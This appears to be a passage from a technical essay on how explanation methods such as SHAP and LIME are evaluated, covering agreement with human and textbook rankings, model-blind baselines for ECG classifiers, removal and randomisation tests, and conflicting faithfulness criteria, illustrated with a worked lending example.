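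### The study behind the metric

Mersha and colleagues randomly selected 100 film reviews and 100 tweets, and three machine-learning experts supplied the human rankings. The table gives the scores of the six explanation methods for DeBERTa-xlarge, the largest of the five language models.

| Explanation method | Film reviews | Tweets |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.9685 | 0.9118 |
| SHAP | 0.6625 | 0.7254 |
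| Grad-CAM | 0.6497 | 0.5926 |
| Input × gradient | 0.3133 | 0.3959 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 0.1984 | 0.3689 |
| Attention | 0.0653 | 0.0593 |

Input × gradient multiplies each input by the gradient of the model's output. Layer-wise relevance propagation passes the prediction back through the network's layers and divides it among the words. The attention method ranks words by the weights the network uses to combine information from different words.

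LIME's lead depends on the model. With BERT-base on tweets, LIME scored 0.47, below SHAP at 0.57 and layer-wise relevance propagation at 0.60. The small gap between SHAP and Grad-CAM on film reviews could easily be due to chance, since the standard error of a mean over 100 texts can be as large as 0.05.

LIME's score of 0.9685 is very high for such a strict metric. With five-word lists, the highest score below a perfect match is 0.8, which occurs when only the fifth word differs. An average of 0.9685 over 100 reviews would therefore require at least 85 perfect matches, or at least 69 with ten-word lists. People rarely agree with each other that closely, and LIME can give different rankings on different runs. The looser definition of rel(k) would make such a score much easier to reach.

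Mersha and colleagues do not report the length of the lists, how well the three experts agreed, or a random baseline, so readers cannot tell whether attention's score of 0.0653 is better than chance. The score would be worse than chance if the lists ranked the same five words, but better than chance if each list contained five words drawn from a long review.

*A Unified Framework with Novel Metrics for Evaluating the Effectiveness of XAI* (Mersha, Yigezu and colleagues, 2025) gives the same agreement scores as the first paper for LIME, SHAP, layer-wise relevance propagation and attention. The figures are identical to four decimal places, so the second paper is not an independent replication.

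Judging whether a review is positive is not a safety-critical task. Sentiment tends to depend on a few obvious words, so explanations can probably match people's judgments more easily than they would for a patient's record with dozens of related measurements.

The other three metrics in the study don't test faithfulness by removing inputs either. Robustness measures how much the explanation's scores change after a small change to the text. That change may delete words, but the metric doesn't record whether the model's prediction changes. Consistency checks whether models trained from different random starting points get similar explanations when their attention weights are similar. Contrastivity measures how far the explanations for opposite classes differ. An explanation could score well on all four metrics even if the model would make the same prediction without its top-ranked words.

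Atanasova and colleagues tested faithfulness by masking words in order of importance, in steps of 10%, and measuring how quickly the model's performance fell. Models that scored high on this test did not necessarily agree closely with people.

### When strict order and top ranks matter

The best argument for a strict score is that the order of inputs can affect what people do. One data scientist told Krishna and colleagues that they often check whether salary is more important than credit score in loan approvals. An explanation that reverses the two would still have a perfect top-5 overlap. In an emergency department, a doctor may have time to check only the first input on the list, so an error there matters more than one further down.

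These reasons for measuring order don't require every input to have exactly the same rank. Kendall's correlation on a short list detects a reversal and still gives credit for the pairs in the right order. Krishna and colleagues also describe a softer version of rank agreement that gives partial credit based on how far apart an input's two positions are. If only the first input matters, the simplest measure is the percentage of cases in which both rankings put the same input first.

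Strict criteria also quickly become harder to meet as the list grows. *Evaluation of Popular XAI Applied to Clinical Prediction Models* measured how often all the explanation methods agreed for a patient across five training runs. On one hospital dataset, they agreed on the leading input in 84% of cases, on the top two in 20%, even with order ignored, and on the top three in less than 3%.

Top-weighted scores put more emphasis on the beginning of the list without requiring exact positions. One of the best known is rank-biased overlap. *Extracting Backbones in Weighted Modular Complex Networks* (2020), a paper on network analysis, gives the formula:

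RBO = Σ (1 − p) × p^(d−1) × A(d)

A(d) is the share of inputs that the two lists have in common in their first d places, and p is a number between 0 and 1 that the analyst chooses. A smaller p puts more weight on the top of the lists. Suppose the scores are rescaled so that identical five-item lists score 1. Compared with A B C D E, the list A B C E D then scores 0.98 and B A C D E scores 0.48 when p = 0.5. When p = 0.9, the scores are 0.96 and 0.76. The choice of p can therefore make the same error look serious or minor, so the team should choose both p and the metric in advance. It should also print the formula, because *Improving Stability Estimates in Adversarial Explainable AI through Alternate Search Methods* (2025) describes the effect of p the wrong way round.

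*Are Your Explanations Reliable?* (2023) favours rank-biased overlap because it takes position into account and can compare lists of different lengths. In a simulation with 50,000 orderings of 50 inputs, rank-biased overlap gave finely graded scores, while the other measures gave zero similarity for more than half of the orderings. Graded scores are useful for searching for small changes to a text that alter its explanation, which is the paper's purpose. They are less clearly an advantage in a safety assessment, where a ranking no better than random should get a score that makes this obvious.

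Other weighted scores use the importance values themselves. *Global Explanations of Neural Networks* (2019) uses versions of Spearman's and Kendall's measures in which inputs with larger values count for more, and cardiology researchers have also used a weighted score. All such scores give the most weight to errors near the top, but those errors do not always do the most harm. If a drug allergy should rank fourth and the explanation ranks it last, a top-weighted score will barely change, even though the allergy may be the one input that should stop the treatment.

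### Ties, related inputs and averages

If people consider inputs A and B equal but the form requires an order, an explanation that puts A and B in the top two places scores either 1.0 or 0.29 on Human-reasoning Agreement, depending on which input people happened to write first. Spearman's correlation can handle ties by giving both inputs the average of their positions, though the short formula with Σd² is then not exact. For a strict metric, the team can score each possible order of the tied inputs and report the mean.

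Related inputs cause a similar problem. In *Elucidating Discrepancy in Explanations of Predictive Models Developed using EMR*, Brankovic, Huang and colleagues (2023) compared models that predict which children will return to hospital within 30 days. In the logistic regression, the number of previous hospital stays ranked first and the square of that number ranked second. An expert would list previous stays only once. If the rest of the expert's list followed the model's order, every later input would be one place higher than in the model's list, and with five-item lists the Human-reasoning Agreement would be 0.2. Merging the two inputs before scoring removes the problem.

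Brankovic and colleagues note that when inputs depend on each other, different models can pick different subsets of them, but they still used rank agreement in that study. In *Evaluation of Popular XAI Applied to Clinical Prediction Models*, the same team left out rank agreement because their clinical collaborator considered it uninformative for vital signs that vary together. They instead used Spearman's correlation over all the inputs, which reduces the penalty when related inputs close in the ranking swap places but still treats them as separate.

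An average can hide the cases that matter most. A mean of 0.6 over 100 patients could come from 100 moderate matches, or from 60 perfect matches and 40 complete failures. A low mean does not show that performance varies between texts, although Mersha and colleagues interpret it that way. A method that scored 0.2 on every text would have a low mean and no variation. On the COMPAS data, Krishna and colleagues also looked at individual defendants and, for 14 of the 15 pairs of explanation methods, found several for whom the two rankings were negatively correlated.

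A rank-biased overlap that looks like moderate agreement can come from two lists that share only one of their top three inputs. *Evaluating Tree Explanation Methods for Anomaly Reasoning* (2020) compared two explanation methods and found a median overlap of 0.61 for the top three inputs. Two lists that start with the same input and share nothing else would get the same score, because their overlaps at the three depths are 1, 1/2 and 1/3, which average 0.61.

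Averaging several metrics can also hide failures. Mersha and colleagues average their four metrics equally. For the smallest model on film reviews, attention-based explanations scored 0.17 for agreement and 0.15 for contrastivity, but 0.58 overall, because their robustness and consistency were near perfect. The high consistency was almost inevitable, since that metric compares explanations with attention weights and these explanations consisted of attention weights.

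The full distribution of scores, including the lowest tenth, is more useful for a safety assessment, as are separate figures for each patient group or type of road scene and for correct and incorrect predictions.

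## Comparing the score with rankings that ignore the model

Any method that picks up the strongest patterns in the data will easily score higher than a random ranking, whether or not it describes the model. A model-blind ranking is a stricter baseline. The analyst computes it from the data alone and scores it against the same reference ranking as the explanation. If it scores as well as the explanation, the explanation's score alone is not evidence about the model, because the analyst could have obtained that score without a model.

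Suppose loan officers rank the ten inputs to a lender's default model, and the model's SHAP ranking has a Spearman correlation of 0.8 with theirs. An analyst who has never seen the model ranks the same inputs by how well each one alone separates past defaulters from borrowers who repaid. If this ranking also has a correlation of 0.8 with the officers' ranking, the match probably comes from the lending history that shaped both the officers' views and the statistics. The SHAP ranking may still be accurate, but a ranking that reflected only the data, and not the model, would have scored just as well.

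### Twenty rankings of heart measurements

In *ECG Feature Importance Rankings*, Mehari, Sundar and colleagues (2023) compared 20 ways of ranking electrocardiogram measurements with the criteria in a cardiology textbook. Five of the 20 rank the measurements without using the model. The researchers assessed these five methods alongside the others, but the five also serve as the comparison described above.

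In an electrocardiogram, each heartbeat begins with a small P wave as the upper chambers activate. The tall QRS complex follows as the lower chambers, the ventricles, activate, and the T wave appears as they recover. The electrocardiogram records each heartbeat from 12 angles, called leads. The researchers used software to extract measurements from each recording, and kept 117 that a cardiologist would typically consider.

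They then trained models to tell healthy people from patients with one of three disorders of electrical conduction. They took the reference from a single textbook, which they chose for its simple, itemised criteria.

| Disorder | What happens | Records, half of them healthy | Measurements in the textbook criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-degree atrioventricular block | The signal reaches the ventricles late | 1,592 | 1: the PR interval, from the start of the P wave to the start of the QRS complex |
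| Right bundle branch block | The path to the right ventricle is blocked | 1,074 | 7: QRS duration and six wave heights |
| Left bundle branch block | The path to the left ventricle is blocked | 1,072 | 14: QRS duration and 13 wave heights |

Fifteen rankings came from five kinds of trained model, including a random forest (a large set of decision trees) and a deep neural network. For SHAP and LIME, the researchers averaged the size of each measurement's contribution over all test patients.

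The simplest rankings that ignore the model assess each measurement separately. One uses the chi-square test of whether a measurement is statistically independent of the diagnosis, and lists the measurements with the strongest evidence against independence first. Another uses the area under the ROC curve, here called separation, which is the chance that a random patient has a higher value than a random healthy person, or a lower one if the disorder reduces the measurement. Separation ranges from 0.5, which is no better than chance, to 1.

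The textbook criteria have no order, so Mehari and colleagues scored only the top five places of each ranking. A textbook measurement earns 5 points in first place, 4 in second, and so on down to 1 in fifth. The score is the total as a percentage of 15, the maximum. A ranking with textbook measurements in first, second and fourth place scores 100 × (5 + 4 + 2)/15 ≈ 73. A random order would average 6 for right bundle branch block, because 7 of the 117 measurements are textbook measurements for it, and 12 for left bundle branch block.

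Atrioventricular block has only one textbook measurement, the PR interval, so the researchers recorded where it ranked. It came first in all five rankings that ignored the model and in 13 of the 15 that used one. Mehari and colleagues re-ran the rankings five times for the 2024 journal version, and the PR interval came first in all 20. Because the rankings that ignored the model also matched the textbook, we can't learn anything distinctive about any of the models from this match.

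The score also leaves out how a model uses the PR interval. The textbook limit is 200 milliseconds, but the software measured 236 of the 796 patients at or below that, and the best cutoff in these data was 184 milliseconds. A model could rank the PR interval first and still apply a different limit from the cardiologist's.

### The same score without a model

The table gives the scores for the other two disorders. The first number in each cell comes from the 2023 preprint, and the second is the average of the five runs in the journal version.

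| Ranking | Right block | Left block | Left block, counting correlated measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chi-square test, no model | 73 → 87 | 33 → 33 | 100 → 100 |
| Separation, no model | 73 → 73 | 33 → 33 | 80 → 80 |
| SHAP on the random forest | 73 → 72 | 33 → 33 | 100 → 94 |
| SHAP on the deep network | 73 → 81 | 33 → 15 | 100 → 71 |
| LIME on the deep network | 0 → 28 | 47 → 2 | 73 → 66 |
| Random order, on average | 6 | 12 | 36 |

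On right bundle branch block, the chi-square test scored 73 in the preprint, the same as SHAP on the random forest and on the deep network. In the journal version, it scored higher than both, and of the 20 rankings, only the coefficients of a logistic regression scored higher still, at 93.

The tie is not surprising. QRS duration alone separates these patients from healthy people almost perfectly (0.993), and the height of the S wave reaches 0.93 in one lead and 0.92 in another. All three measurements are in the textbook, presumably because doctors found that they distinguish patients from healthy people. A statistical test for the same property will therefore find many of the same measurements.

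The deep network correctly classified all of the roughly one hundred test records for right bundle branch block. In the preprint, SHAP's ranking of the network's inputs scored 73 and LIME's scored 0. Both methods were explaining the same network, so the difference comes from the methods. Unless SHAP and LIME measure different kinds of importance, at least one of the rankings misdescribes the network, and comparing them with a textbook cannot show which.

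The gap narrowed to 81 against 28 in the journal version, where LIME's scores had a standard deviation of 18 points across runs. A single run could have given a much higher or lower score.

### Points for a measurement that barely separates the groups

For left bundle branch block, the preprint gives LIME on the deep network 47 points for agreement with cardiologists and SHAP 33. LIME ranked first one of the two measurements that are worst at separating patients from healthy people. Both are wave heights, and with values of 0.5002 and 0.5009, they hardly separate the two groups at all. Because both are on the textbook list, ranking one of them first gave LIME 5 of the 15 available points, or 33 of its 47. The rest came from another textbook measurement in fourth place. QRS duration, the best separator at 0.996, was not in LIME's top five.

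LIME's ranking for right bundle branch block was similarly odd, with the two weakest separators in second and fifth place. Neither is in the textbook criteria for that disorder, so LIME got no points for them. LIME received a third of the maximum score for this behaviour in one case and nothing in the other, depending only on what the textbook listed.

A measurement that separates the groups poorly on its own can still be useful in combination with others. A person's weight today may not distinguish patients who are retaining fluid from others, but it can when combined with last week's weight. The network could have used wave height this way, so LIME's decision to rank it first could have been correct. Finding out would require changing the wave height and observing the network's output, as the removal tests in the next section do.

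The LIME result did not hold in the journal version, where LIME's average score on left bundle branch block was 2, with a standard deviation of 3, and the weak separators were far down its ranking. For right bundle branch block, the weak separators were in the top 23 of all four LIME rankings in the preprint but below 100th in all of them in the journal version. The variation between runs is much too small to explain such a large and consistent change, which suggests that the calculation differed between the two versions.

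The journal version still had the scoring problem. Its best score on left bundle branch block was 60, for a Gaussian process model, and 27 of those points came from ranking one of the two weak separators second.

### T waves and correlated measurements

Most rankings scored poorly on left bundle branch block, although every model classified all the test records correctly. The main reason is that many rankings placed T-wave measurements in the top five, and these earned no points because the textbook's criteria for this disorder use only the QRS complex. In the preprint, T-wave shape in lead I was in the top five in 11 of the 20 rankings, and T-wave shape in lead V6 in nine.

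T waves do differ between the patients and healthy people. In lead I, 99% of healthy people had a single upright T wave, while 72% of the patients had an inverted one and another 24% had one that started downwards and then rose. Mehari and colleagues suggest that changes in the QRS complex probably cause the changes in the T wave. In the three leads where T-wave shape ranked highly, its correlations with QRS duration were −0.82, 0.77 and −0.79, so a model can get much of the same information from either.

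The researchers therefore calculated a second score that also gives points for any measurement that has a correlation of at least 0.7, positive or negative, with one on the textbook list. In the preprint, this raised SHAP's score from 33 to 100 on both the random forest and the deep network. Some of the added measurements are almost duplicates. For example, the total height of the wave in lead I has a correlation of 0.94 with the height of its R peak, which is on the list, so it would be unreasonable to count the total height as an error.

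But a high value is much easier to reach on the second score. It adds 28 measurements to the original 14, so a random order would average 36 instead of 12. The chi-square ranking's score also rose, from 33 to 100, and in the journal version it was the only ranking with a perfect score. Correlation can explain why an explanation ranking disagrees with a textbook, but allowing for correlation did not help separate the rankings that used a model from those that did not.

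The 0.7 correlation cut-off also affects the score. For right bundle branch block, the height of the S wave in lead V2 separates the groups at 0.92 and was among the top five features in seven rankings. It got no credit because its correlation with the textbook's S-wave measurement in the neighbouring lead V1 is only 0.67.

Giving credit for correlated measurements can also hide a weakness in the model. T waves also change in other heart conditions. In *Interpretable detection of left ventricular hypertrophy using commercial ECG features*, T-wave measurements in lead V6 ranked first under SHAP for detecting a thickened heart muscle. A model that learned to recognise left bundle branch block mainly from T waves might wrongly diagnose the block in these patients. A test set containing only healthy people and patients with the block would not reveal this.

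Aston, Mehari and colleagues (2022) set a harder task in *Multi-Class ECG Feature Importance Rankings*, and their results show how much the comparison group matters. They used 500 records from each of the three disorders and 500 from healthy people, and ranked measurements by how well they distinguished each group from the other three. QRS duration became a much weaker sign of right bundle branch block, with its separation falling from 0.99 to 0.77, because left bundle branch block also lengthens it. For left bundle branch block, none of the five most common top measurements were the same as in the simpler task.

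Chi-square again did about as well as SHAP. On right bundle branch block it scored 53, against 47 for SHAP on the random forest and 40 on the deep network. On left bundle branch block, chi-square and SHAP on the random forest both scored 0, and both rose to 60 when correlated measurements counted. SHAP on the deep network scored higher, at 27 without correlated measurements and 87 with them. The deep network's results need some caution, since Mehari and colleagues later attributed some of its odd rankings to a failure to put the measurements on a common scale.

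### Valid signals outside the textbook

Mehari and colleagues say the T-wave finding is surprising because clinicians do not conventionally consider those features when diagnosing left bundle branch block. The textbook they chose does leave those features out, but other standards include them. *AHA/ACCF/HRS Recommendations for the Standardization and Interpretation of the Electrocardiogram* (Surawicz, Childers and colleagues, 2009) lists among the American criteria that T waves usually point in the opposite direction to the QRS complex. The European criteria of 2021 are more specific, describing the expected direction of the T wave in leads I, V6 and aVR, the three leads that stood out in the preprint.

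If the researchers had added T-wave shape in those leads to their list, chi-square and SHAP on the deep network would each have scored at least 53 instead of 33, because both had at least two of the three measurements in their top five. The same network would have appeared to agree more with cardiologists only because of the choice of book.

Cardiologists do not agree on a single definition of left bundle branch block either. *Defining left bundle branch block* (Calle, Timmermans and De Pooter, 2022) examined 281 patients who had the disorder by conventional criteria. All met the European definition of 2013, but only 12% met every part of the 2021 version. *Strauss‐Defined LBBB Identifies Patients With Improved Outcomes After CRT‐D* (Saplaouras, Pamporis and colleagues, 2026) applied six published definitions to the same 109 patients, and between 42 and 85 qualified, depending on the definition.

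They also compared the definitions with how patients responded to a pacemaker that coordinates the two ventricles. Of the 68 patients who met the Strauss definition, which has no T-wave criterion, 52 responded, compared with 12 of the 41 who did not meet it. Of the 42 who met the 2021 European definition, which does have one, 31 responded, compared with 33 of the other 67. This was a retrospective study at one hospital, and a good predictor of treatment response need not be the best definition of the disorder. Still, patient outcomes offer a way to choose between reference standards without relying on a particular textbook.

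### What the scores support

The scores show that SHAP's top five contained textbook measurements far more often than a random ranking would, at least for right bundle branch block. Scores also differed widely between explanation methods. In the preprint, permutation importance scored 0 on the deep network for both bundle branch blocks. Since the network was accurate, a developer who got that result would have reason to investigate the method. One possible cause is correlation between measurements, because shuffling one barely reduces accuracy if others carry the same information.

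Mehari and colleagues conclude that SHAP and LIME generally agree well with the measurements cardiologists use, that the chi-square test also performs well, and that permutation methods do poorly. The preprint had recommended SHAP but not LIME. They present the work as an evaluation of ranking methods and a possible source of new medical knowledge, and say they are not directly advocating explanations in diagnostic tools. They do not claim that a high score means a model is safe.

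If other tests have shown that SHAP describes the network accurately, a high agreement score indicates that the network relies on measurements that cardiologists also use. A network that relied on a hospital's marker would have scored lower. A defender of agreement scores could therefore fairly object that a tie with chi-square proves too little. But this evidence comes from the other tests and the score together. The score alone cannot distinguish an explanation that reflects the network from one that reflects the data, and the contrast between SHAP and LIME shows that an explanation's accuracy cannot be assumed.

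### Comparisons for individual signals

The chi-square test produces one ranking for a whole dataset, so heat maps of individual recordings need a different comparison that ignores the model. Gumpfer, Guckert and colleagues (2026) used the signal itself in *Beyond Local Inspection*. They assumed that a trivial "explanation" would assign importance in proportion to the height of the electrocardiogram at each moment. They compared this baseline with 13 explanation methods on networks that read raw recordings from the public collection Mehari and colleagues had used.

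Clinical guidelines specify which part of the heartbeat to inspect for each of four heart conditions. The researchers combined the explanations of many heartbeats and measured how much of the importance fell in that part. The table shows some of the results. Integrated Gradients adds up the network's gradients along a path from a blank signal to the real one. Ischaemia is a reduced blood supply to the heart muscle.

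| Share of importance in the guideline region | Ischaemia | Right bundle branch block |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 38.1% | 31.9% |
| Signal height, no model | 35.1% | 60.7% |
| Integrated Gradients | 29.0% | 96.2% |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 4.6% | 97.0% |
| The same, using only the sign of the signal | 63.8% | 87.0% |

For right bundle branch block, doctors inspect the QRS complex, which is the tallest part of the trace, so a ranking by signal height alone scores almost twice as much as chance. For ischaemia, they inspect the low, flat stretch before the T wave, and seven of the 13 methods scored lower than the signal-height ranking on this condition. Nine methods scored below chance on at least one of the four conditions.

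Beating a model-blind comparison on one condition is therefore not enough. Layer-wise relevance propagation did so easily on right bundle branch block, but it tended to assign more importance where the signal was taller, and it almost entirely missed the region that matters for ischaemia. For this reason, Gumpfer and colleagues recommend judging each method by its worst condition. The version that uses the signal's sign but not its size did best on that test, though they add that even this result does not establish that the method describes the network accurately.

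They also rescale each score so that chance counts as 0 and a perfect score as 1:

rescaled score = (score − baseline) / (100 − baseline)

The same formula can use a ranking that ignores the model as its baseline. With chi-square's score of 73 from the preprint as the baseline, both SHAP rankings for right bundle branch block would get (73 − 73)/27 = 0, and the logistic regression's coefficients, which scored 93, would get 0.74. With chi-square's score of 87 from the journal version, the coefficients would get 0.46, and both SHAP rankings would be negative.

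### Using the comparison in practice

The result can depend on which model-blind ranking is used. In the preprint, the five rankings scored between 13 and 73 on right bundle branch block. SHAP also scored 73, so a developer who reported only the weakest ranking could claim that SHAP was far ahead. It is safer to choose several rankings before seeing the scores and compare the explanation with the best of them. Repeating the calculation also matters because SHAP's score on the deep network had a standard deviation of 11 points over the five runs.

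For text, an analyst could rank words by how strongly each is associated with positive or negative labels in the training data. In film reviews like those Mersha and colleagues used, this ranking would probably put *fantastic* and *delightful* near the top without any language model.

Researchers still often cite agreement with medical knowledge as support for a model without making this comparison. *Explainable Transfer Learning with Residual Attention BiLSTM* (2025) notes that chest pain type, maximum heart rate and other leading SHAP inputs to a heart-disease model are consistent with clinical guidelines. *Shift-Invariant Feature Attribution in the Application of Wireless Electrocardiograms* (2026) summarises a study of SHAP and LIME for conduction disorders, apparently the one by Mehari and colleagues, as "demonstrating strong agreement with clinical knowledge", but does not mention that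 a chi-square test agreed just as strongly.

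## Testing whether the explanation describes the model

An explanation that scores higher than every model-blind ranking may still be wrong about what the model used. To find out, an analyst has to test the model itself by changing its inputs or weights, or by comparing the explanation with a rule that is already known. An invented lender shows what goes wrong when analysts rely on agreement with experts instead of these tests.

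The lender scores each applicant with a simple formula:

risk = 4 × postcode + 1 × debt + 0.5 × missed payments

One applicant has a value of 1 for all three inputs, which gives a risk of 5.5. Relative to a baseline of 0, postcode adds 4 points, debt adds 1 and missed payments add 0.5. The true order of importance is therefore postcode, debt, missed payments, but credit experts rank the inputs in reverse. The table compares a faithful explanation with a false one that repeats the experts' order.

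| | Faithful explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Order | Postcode, debt, missed payments | Missed payments, debt, postcode |
| Spearman correlation with the experts | −1 | +1 |
| Risk after setting the top input to 0 | 1.5 | 5.0 |
| Risk after setting the top two to 0 | 0.5 | 4.0 |

A team that chose the explanation with the higher agreement score would pick the false one. It would believe that the model uses people's payment records, when it mostly uses where they live. The team could detect this error by setting a single input to 0, but not from the agreement score.

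The experts may still be right about why borrowers default. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) points out that the inputs that produce an outcome may differ from those that influence a model's prediction.

### Removing and inserting inputs

The last two rows of the table are a removal test. If an explanation is faithful, removing its top inputs should change the prediction sharply. The reverse test keeps only those inputs. Postcode alone gives a risk of 4.0, and missed payments alone give 0.5. For longer rankings, researchers remove the inputs one by one from the top and plot the prediction at each step. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes the matching insertion curve for images, which starts from a blurred picture and restores the most important parts first. The model's score should rise quickly if the ranking is faithful.

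Removal tests catch explanations that name inputs the model ignores, but they can miss inputs that substitute for each other. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, give the example of a credit penalty that applies if either of two factors is adverse. If both are, removing one leaves the penalty in place, so each factor looks unimportant until the analyst removes both.

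Small changes can also have no effect. Rawal, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth*, describe a model that answers yes whenever one of its two inputs is above 0 and ignores the other. If both inputs equal 2, slightly changing either one leaves the answer at yes, so the test cannot show which input the model uses. A large enough change would show which one it uses, but may produce a case unlike anything in the data.

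The main weakness of removal tests is that they can produce unnatural inputs. A loan application with no debt is ordinary, but a photograph with thousands of scattered grey dots is not, and a model may fail on it because of the dots rather than the missing information. Oliva and Lago-Fernández (2026) scored five explanation methods on an image classifier in *A Human-Centered Validation of the Explainability-Performance Coefficient*, using a removal score on which 1 is close to ideal and 0 or less is a failure. When they replaced pixels with a uniform value, Grad-CAM came first with 0.21 and Integrated Gradients scored 0.06. When they blurred the pixels instead, Integrated Gradients came first with 0.80 and Grad-CAM came last with 0.20.

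Their explanation is that Grad-CAM marks compact areas, so removing them creates few artificial edges. Methods that rank individual pixels leave scattered holes, which disrupt the classifier even when the removed pixels were unimportant.

One remedy is to choose the replacement value by experiment. In *DocXEval*, Saifullah, Dembinsky and colleagues (2026) replaced between 10% and 80% of a document's contents at random, using several candidate values, and chose the value that reduced the model's performance least. They reason that every candidate removes information, so any extra drop in performance probably comes from the input looking strange. But a replacement may also reduce performance less because it leaves information behind, as when a lightly blurred parachute is still recognisable.

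### Randomising the model

In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues proposed a test that needs no replacement value. The analyst replaces the model's trained weights with random numbers and recomputes the explanation. If the explanation hardly changes, it cannot describe what the model learned. A companion test retrains the model on shuffled labels. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, the most discussed result was that two kinds of heat map, guided backpropagation and deconvolution, failed the test with random weights.

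This test also detects any ranking that ignores the model. For example, the chi-square rankings of heart measurements in the previous section would stay the same whatever the model's weights were. The test with shuffled labels would not detect them, because chi-square rankings change with the labels.

An explanation must pass both tests to be faithful, but passing them is far from sufficient. Suppose a method ranks the lender's inputs in reverse order of importance. Random weights would change its ranking, so it would pass. For the lender's real formula, it would rank missed payments first, then debt, then postcode, which matches the experts' order but is the reverse of how much each input matters in the formula.

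### Planting a known cause

Researchers can also build a fault into a model and check whether the explanation reveals it. They first have to confirm that the fault affects the model's output, because otherwise a faithful explanation should leave it out.

The model in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) learned to associate sheep with an artificial patch in the training pictures. Without the patch, it often mistook sheep for cows. For one of these mistakes, Grad-CAM highlighted the sheep, where a person would also look. Grad-CAM could not reveal the cause, which was the missing patch. The researchers found the cause by tracing which training pictures had most influenced the prediction, and these showed sheep with the patch.

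Something similar may happen with text. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) tested whether SHAP could pick out the features changed by a known edit, using 100 pairs of texts that differed by such an edit. These features were patterns of activity inside a language model, not words. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, SHAP scored 0.79 when the edit inserted something and 0.52 when it removed something. A single planted-cause test could therefore have made SHAP look useful or useless, depending on the edit.

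Rawal and colleagues tested a harder case, in which the model's builder tries to hide the planted cause. Their ten models, trained on lending and criminal-justice data, made decisions from a protected attribute such as sex or race. But the models behaved differently on the artificial records that LIME or SHAP creates, so that these methods would attribute the decisions to a harmless decoy input. The researchers checked whether two removal-style scores would rank an explanation that named the protected attribute above one that named a decoy.

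One score is higher when a slight change to the top-ranked input changes the prediction more. It failed for three of the ten models. For one lending model, it scored the explanation that named the decoy higher (0.148) than the one that named the applicant's sex (0.032). The other score is higher when changes to the remaining inputs change the prediction less, and it failed for seven models. A disguise designed to fool LIME and SHAP can also work against tests that create artificial records in a similar way.

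Their own measure passed all ten checks. It uses only real cases, and predicts the model's output for each person from the people most similar on the top-ranked inputs. This avoids unnatural records, but an input that is only correlated with the real cause can predict the output just as well. If every postcode had its own income level, an explanation that named income would score as highly as one that named postcode, even if the model used only postcode.

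### Using models with readable workings

With a formula like the lender's, the analyst can compare the explanation directly with the coefficients. Many benchmarks do this and treat the order of the coefficients as the correct ranking for every case. Rawal and colleagues object that the correct explanation should vary from case to case.

The benchmark would penalise an accurate explanation for a second applicant to the invented lender. This person has a postcode value of 0 and a value of 1 for both debt and missed payments, so the risk is 1.5 and postcode adds nothing to it. The faithful order is therefore debt, missed payments, postcode, which has a Spearman correlation of −0.5 with the order of the coefficients. Multiplying each coefficient by the input's distance from the baseline fixes the benchmark.

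The same correction matters for LIME, whose coefficients describe how the prediction would respond to a small change in an input, not how much that input contributed. Reading them as contributions caused much of LIME's apparent failure on a dataset of bank loans. Oliva and Lago-Fernández measured a removal score of −0.21 using the coefficients alone, and 0.57 after multiplying them by each applicant's input values, just above SHAP's 0.55.

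Comparing only the order of the inputs also hides large differences between models. Rawal and colleagues point out that an explanation of a two-input model would get the same rank score whether the model's coefficients were 0.99 and 0.01 or 0.99 and 0.98. A method that describes a simple formula accurately may also fail on a neural network with many interacting inputs, which is usually the kind of model that needs explaining.

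### Why faithfulness tests disagree

Some disagreement comes from measures that work badly. Saifullah and colleagues tested 13 explanation methods with 17 measures on models that read scanned documents. Five of the faithfulness measures ranked the methods in much the same order. Two others, infidelity and monotonicity, agreed with none of the rest. Monotonicity was usually 0 because slight noise was enough for a method to fail the test, and infidelity gave nearly every method the same score.

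Agreement among the five tests is weaker evidence than it seems, because they all replace inputs and record the effect. Occlusion, which ranked first overall, also replaces inputs, and it used the same replacement values as the tests. Rawal and colleagues show mathematically that a score based on artificial changes to a case favours explanation methods fitted to the same kind of changes. Such a score can favour LIME or SHAP, depending on the changes chosen.

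The three methods that did best overall in the document study also produced conflicting explanations of the same model. On one collection of scanned documents, a method based on attention weights indicated that the model relied mainly on the page image, while Integrated Gradients indicated that it relied mainly on the text. High ranks on faithfulness measures therefore did not establish which input the model mainly used.

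Other disagreements would remain even if measurement were perfect. Shanklin and colleagues analysed eight faithfulness criteria and sorted them into three groups. The first group checks whether the importance values predict changes in the model's score, the second whether removing the top inputs lowers the score, and the third whether the top inputs are enough to support it. They constructed a model with four inputs, here called A to D, that gives one case a score of 20. Of three explanations of this case, each does best on a different criterion.

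| Top two inputs | Error in predicting the effect of removing each input (lower is better) | Score with only the top two kept (higher is better) | Score with the top two removed (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| B and C | 25.5 | 7 | 5 |
| C and D | 28 | 6 | 1 |

Removing A alone lowers the score by 12 points, far more than removing any other input alone, exactly as the explanation in the top row predicts. But with only A and B present, the score is just 1. Both measurements are correct. An explanation can claim that the prediction depends on certain inputs or that those inputs are sufficient for it, and one claim can be true when the other is false.

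An analyst using SHAP also has to choose which version to use and what to compare the case with. Saifullah and colleagues count Kernel SHAP, Gradient SHAP and Deep SHAP as three separate methods. To see the effect of the comparison, suppose the lender compares its first applicant with a neighbour who has the same postcode value but no debt or missed payments. Their risks differ by 1.5, of which debt accounts for 1, missed payments for 0.5 and postcode for nothing. The ranking becomes debt, missed payments, postcode, and its correlation with the experts' ranking rises from −1 to 0.5, though the model has not changed. The ranking accurately explains why the applicant's risk differs from the neighbour's, but it leaves out the effect of the postcode they share.

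Shanklin and colleagues examine this choice for the notices that US lenders must send to refused applicants. Researchers at Wells Fargo had proposed a Shapley method that compares the applicant with an approved profile, and their example used a profile with a favourable value for every input. Shanklin and colleagues argue for a profile close to the approval threshold, because the notice should explain why this applicant fell short.

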